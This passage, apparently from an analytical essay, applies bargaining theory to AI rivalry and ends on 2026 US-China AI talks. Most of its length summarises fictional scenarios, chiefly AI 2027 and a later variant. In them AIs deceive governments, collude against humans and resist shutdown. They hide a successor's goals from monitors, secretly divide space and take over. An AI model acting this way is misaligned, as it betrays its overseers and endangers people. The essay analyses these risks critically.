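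Leaders may also gain from a war whose costs fall mostly on their citizens. In the 100-unit example, war costs A 12 units and B 8, which leaves 20 units of room for a deal. Suppose each leader would benefit from everything their country wins but bear only a quarter of its costs, because soldiers and taxpayers bear the rest. War is then worth 57 units to A's leader and 38 to B's, which leaves only 5 units of room for a deal. If war would also help A's leader stay in office, and this is worth another 6 units to that leader, the two leaders together would need 101 units to keep the peace, but only 100 are available. They fight, although both countries would do better with a deal. Robot armies might make this problem worse, since voters probably mind losing machines less than losing soldiers.

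A government also cannot change its country's goals by decree. It can sign a treaty or amend the constitution, but the same voters, officials and soldiers remain, and a later government may undo the change. Two states could come closest to Dai's merger by handing their weapons, computers and factories to a jointly built AI and giving up every means of retraining it or switching it off.

The original argument fits companies better than states. Most shareholders want money, so two companies can express the weights as percentages of stock, and courts can enforce the merger contract.

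### When an AI bargains for its owner

A capable AI might make up for some of these weaknesses. It could find trades that human negotiators overlook, or work out which terms a divided government would accept. But the state or company that owns the AI would then rely on advice it may be unable to check.

Suppose A's adviser puts A's chance of winning a war at 50 per cent when it is really 60. A concludes that war is worth 40 units to each side and settles for an even split. With the correct estimate, the Nash solution would have given A 58 units. An adviser that secretly favoured B could cause this loss without recommending a deal.

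An AI might also bargain for itself while appearing to act for its owner. Forecasters have published two fictional scenarios in which this happens. The scenarios show what the forecasters find plausible, but they are not evidence that it would happen.

### A joint successor in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a story about an AI race with two endings. In the ending where the race continues, the leading American company builds Agent-5, a superintelligence with goals its makers never intended. Its Chinese counterpart, DeepCent-2, has different unintended goals. DeepCent-2 recognises what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same, and the two agree to support each other's interests against the humans.

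Agent-5 then convinces the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, and the Chinese AIs make the same argument about America in Beijing. Both countries build huge arsenals and let AIs run the factories, until in 2029 they agree to stop. At the AIs' suggestion, each country will replace its AI with a joint successor, Consensus-1, whose goal is supposed to be for both America and China to flourish. The two AIs design it together, and international monitors watch as each country replaces the software on its chips.

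The deal is a compromise between the two AIs, and Consensus-1 pursues a mixture of their goals. The AIs have deceived the governments about whose goals those are, and checking which program the chips run doesn't reveal the deception. In 2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons, because people are in the way of its factories.

For the AIs, this is the merger Dai imagined, and it prevents a war between them. It assumes they can build a successor both can trust, which Gatlen doubts. Kokotajlo and colleagues admit that much of their story is guesswork.

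### Three AIs divide space

In 2026 a researcher who worked with the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published a version of that scenario with two main changes. Two American rivals are only a month behind the leading American company, whose AI, Agent-4, resists being shut down. Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and allies itself with China's leading AI, later called Deep-2. It then releases itself to the public, and more than a dozen governments start to use it. The two rivals merge, and the smaller one's shareholders receive 40 per cent of the new company. Its AI, Elara-3, serves the United States faithfully.

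By the end of 2027, Agent-4 and Deep-2 control many weapons but put their chance of taking over the world at only 10 per cent. They secretly contact Elara-3 and offer to leave Earth alone in return for most of space. The three AIs agree that Deep-2 will get 50 per cent, Agent-4 25 per cent, and Elara-3 25 per cent on behalf of the United States and its allies. They also design a new AI to enforce the agreement, again named Consensus-1.

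In the scenario, the human side gives up three-quarters of space, although it would probably have won a war, because Elara-3 minds the death and destruction a war would cause. Like the people it represents, Elara-3 also dislikes risk and would accept a smaller share to avoid any chance of losing everything. Agent-4 and Deep-2 expect to become irrelevant if they wait, and they consider control of whole galaxies worth the risk of annihilation.

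The Nash solution gives a rough estimate of the losses each attitude could cause. Suppose Agent-4 and Deep-2 form one side, which values every unit equally and has a 10 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy 20 of the 100 units.

| Attitude of the human side | Human side's share | The two AIs' share |
|---|---|---|
| Values every unit equally | 82 | 18 |
| Dislikes risk (square-root utility) | 78 | 22 |
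| Dislikes risk and finds war as bad as surrendering everything | 31 | 69 |
| Dislikes risk and finds war somewhat worse than surrendering everything | 25 | 75 |

On these figures, dislike of risk reduces the human side's share by only about 4 units, while its horror of war reduces it by around 50. A stronger dislike of risk would have a larger effect. The scenario includes no formula for the split, so this is only one way to arrive at it. But it suggests that a side can be far stronger than its rivals and still get a poor deal if everyone knows it would rather surrender than fight.

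Such a side also gives its rivals a reason to make threats. In the scenario, Elara-3 grants that dismissing such threats might normally be rational, but it advises the White House to make a deal because Agent-4 and Deep-2, unlike human leaders, don't fear retaliation.

This is a division of resources, and the AIs never merge their goals. Agent-4 and Deep-2 eventually leave Earth to reshape planets for their own purposes, and Elara-3 goes on serving the United States. Consensus-1 enforces the division by stopping each of them from taking more than its share, and doesn't maximise a weighted sum of their goals. The author compares the earlier alliance between Agent-4 and Deep-2 to a corporate merger, but those two also keep separate goals. They cooperate because neither can seize power alone, and each would betray the other if it could.

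The three AIs still have to trust their enforcer, as they would a successor. They are fairly but not entirely certain that they have built the agreement into it. They also need nearly a year to manufacture enough chips that can run only Consensus-1. In the meantime, a public arms-control treaty shuts down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power, at great cost to the economy. Agent-4 and Deep-2 stay ready to attack if the treaty collapses.

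The author has doubts about this ending and finds it hard to say whether it is more likely than the deal breaking down and leading to a world war. The author chose the peaceful version partly because it was easier to model. Two earlier attempts ran into problems: an ending without Consensus-1, and one in which Consensus-1 protected the interests of many nations. The idea for Consensus-1 came from *AI 2027*, whose lead author also helped choose the events of the second scenario. The two scenarios are therefore not independent evidence that rival AIs would build a joint enforcer or successor.

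### Parties outside the deal

In both scenarios, AIs settle the future of people who know nothing about the negotiations. China's leaders hear about the public treaty in the second scenario, but Deep-2 never tells them about the division of space. Elara-3 later helps to overthrow them, and they realise too late that their own AI has betrayed them. The governments that took in Agent-4 get no share of space in return. Most Americans don't know about the deal either. The White House does because Elara-3 reports the whole conversation, and American leaders would have had no other way to learn of it in time to object.

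An efficient deal between two parties can be bad for a third. Suppose C owns 10 of the 100 units and can defend them against A or B alone but not against both together. C is safe while A and B are rivals, but if they make peace, they can take C's 10 units and divide those too. The Nash solution includes only A's and B's gains, so C's loss doesn't count against the deal.

Countries without advanced AI could be in C's position, and so could the citizens of a country whose AI no longer serves them. Owning something the bargainers need, such as chip factories, would give them some protection. A formal right to veto the deal would help only while they could enforce it.

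### Unions of rival states and firms

Human rivals have sometimes merged, and their mergers show how they handled problems that AIs might solve by rewriting themselves. England and Scotland had shared a monarch since 1603 but kept separate parliaments. By 1705, the Scottish Parliament had passed a law allowing it to choose a different monarch from England's, and the English Parliament had responded with a law that would ban Scotland's main exports to England unless the Scots agreed to negotiate.

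In 1707 England and Scotland became one state with one parliament. Scotland received 45 of the 558 seats in the House of Commons, about 8 per cent. That was between its share of the population (roughly a sixth) and its share of the combined revenue (less than 3 per cent). Either would have been a plausible basis for setting the weights.

Many Scots hated the union, and crowds rioted against it. In 1713 a motion in the House of Lords to dissolve it failed by only four votes. The union probably survived in part because the Scots kept their own church, courts and legal system instead of leaving everything to the joint parliament, and because their merchants gained access to trade with England's colonies. Scotland also no longer had an army of its own that an unhappy government could use. Supporters of the exiled Stuart kings rebelled in 1715 and 1745, and lost both times.

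The union has lasted even though it can be reversed. In 2014 Scotland held a referendum on independence, and 55 per cent of voters chose to stay. Neither country was about to gain a decisive weapon by leaving, so a right to leave was much less dangerous than it would be for rivals close to building superintelligence.

The merger of the carmakers Daimler-Benz and Chrysler went worse. They announced it in 1998 as a "merger of equals". Two years later the chief executive, Jürgen Schrempp, who had previously run Daimler, told the Financial Times that he had always meant Chrysler to become a division of the merged company, and that he had kept quiet because Chrysler would otherwise have refused. Investors sued, and the company paid $300 million to settle one of the cases. Chrysler later lost a great deal of money, and Daimler sold most of the business in 2007.

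Chrysler's managers had misjudged their partner's intentions, the mistake B fears making in a merger with A. The investors at least recovered some money because both companies were subject to courts, but a state that had handed over its weapons on false assurances would have no court in which to sue.

### Sharing AI without merging

Governments could share AI development and still keep their separate goals. The most ambitious proposals are for a joint international project, such as the Multinational AGI Consortium that Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023. It would be the only body allowed to develop the most advanced AI, so no member could gain a lead by building its own, provided that inspectors could find secret projects. This would be a pooled outcome if the members shared control of the results. But they would still have to agree on what the consortium's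 AI should do, and one of them might seize the site where it runs.

The United States proposed something similar for nuclear technology in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Americans would have given up their bombs only after inspections were in place, while the Soviet Union wanted them to destroy the bombs first. Each side wanted the other to take the first risk, and the plan failed.

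Less ambitiously, the leading country could give others some control over its project. In the second scenario, the United States offers its closest allies seats on the committee that oversees its AI. Only American members vote on most day-to-day matters, but allies can vote on decisions that might give the United States a decisive advantage in a war. This addresses the commitment problem directly because the allies can object before power shifts, but it works only if the Americans obey the vote.

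The leader could also keep control and share the benefits. In the scenario, the United States sets aside 15 per cent of its AI computing power for countries that accept inspections. Many refuse because they would still depend on American goodwill and have no guarantee of access to later models. A real proposal from 2020, the Windfall Clause, asks companies to promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. Such promises cost little while the profits are hypothetical. But if one company or country became powerful enough to earn them, others might no longer be able to make it pay.

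Some officials would rather race. In June 2026 Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" for America on AI (Seth, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). Racing appeals to the side that expects to win, since it would otherwise have to share the prize. But a rival that expects to lose may attack before the race is over.

Deterrence relies on that threat. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a strategy they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states would sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI. States might start with cyberattacks and then bomb data centres if necessary. This could prevent a sudden shift in power without requiring either side to trust the other, but each side would have to notice in time that its rival was close to a breakthrough, and a false alarm could start a war.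 In the second scenario, an Iranian drone attack on a data centre, which Iran justifies as self-defence, helps cause the crisis.

These approaches can also work together. States that fear sabotage have more reason to accept a joint project, because racing is worth less to them.

### What the United States and China have agreed

China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The next round was to take place by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments'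 statements, which are nearly the same except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence".

Bessent described what he expected from the dialogue on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he hoped the two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them. He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. Six days later, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and China objected.

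Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Trump announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ reports that he did not say what these would be or when the two governments would negotiate them.

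Bessent was more specific about military AI, saying both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither government put this in a written statement after the talks. They also haven't explained how they would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, and they still have to decide which operations count as major. A commander who approves whatever an AI recommends might satisfy the agreement as Bessent described it.

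The incident channel is also unfinished. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other. Even a prompt warning might not settle the most important question, which is whether the incident was a deliberate attack. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power grid, Washington would have to convince Beijing that it hadn't ordered the break-in, even though it would probably say the same if it had.

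Other countries also have an interest in these arrangements. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal, but the channel will connect only Washington and Beijing.

The two governments have agreed to exchange information and have made at least one promise about military AI that neither can yet check. They haven't agreed to limit how powerful their AI systems become. They don't share control of any AI system or the income from one, so they have no pooled outcome in the bargaining argument's sense. A merger would require them to hand over the weapons and computers they are still competing to build.

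Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, considers even an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", as The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. In his view, the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Both therefore have reason to hope for better terms later. The two governments scheduled the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.
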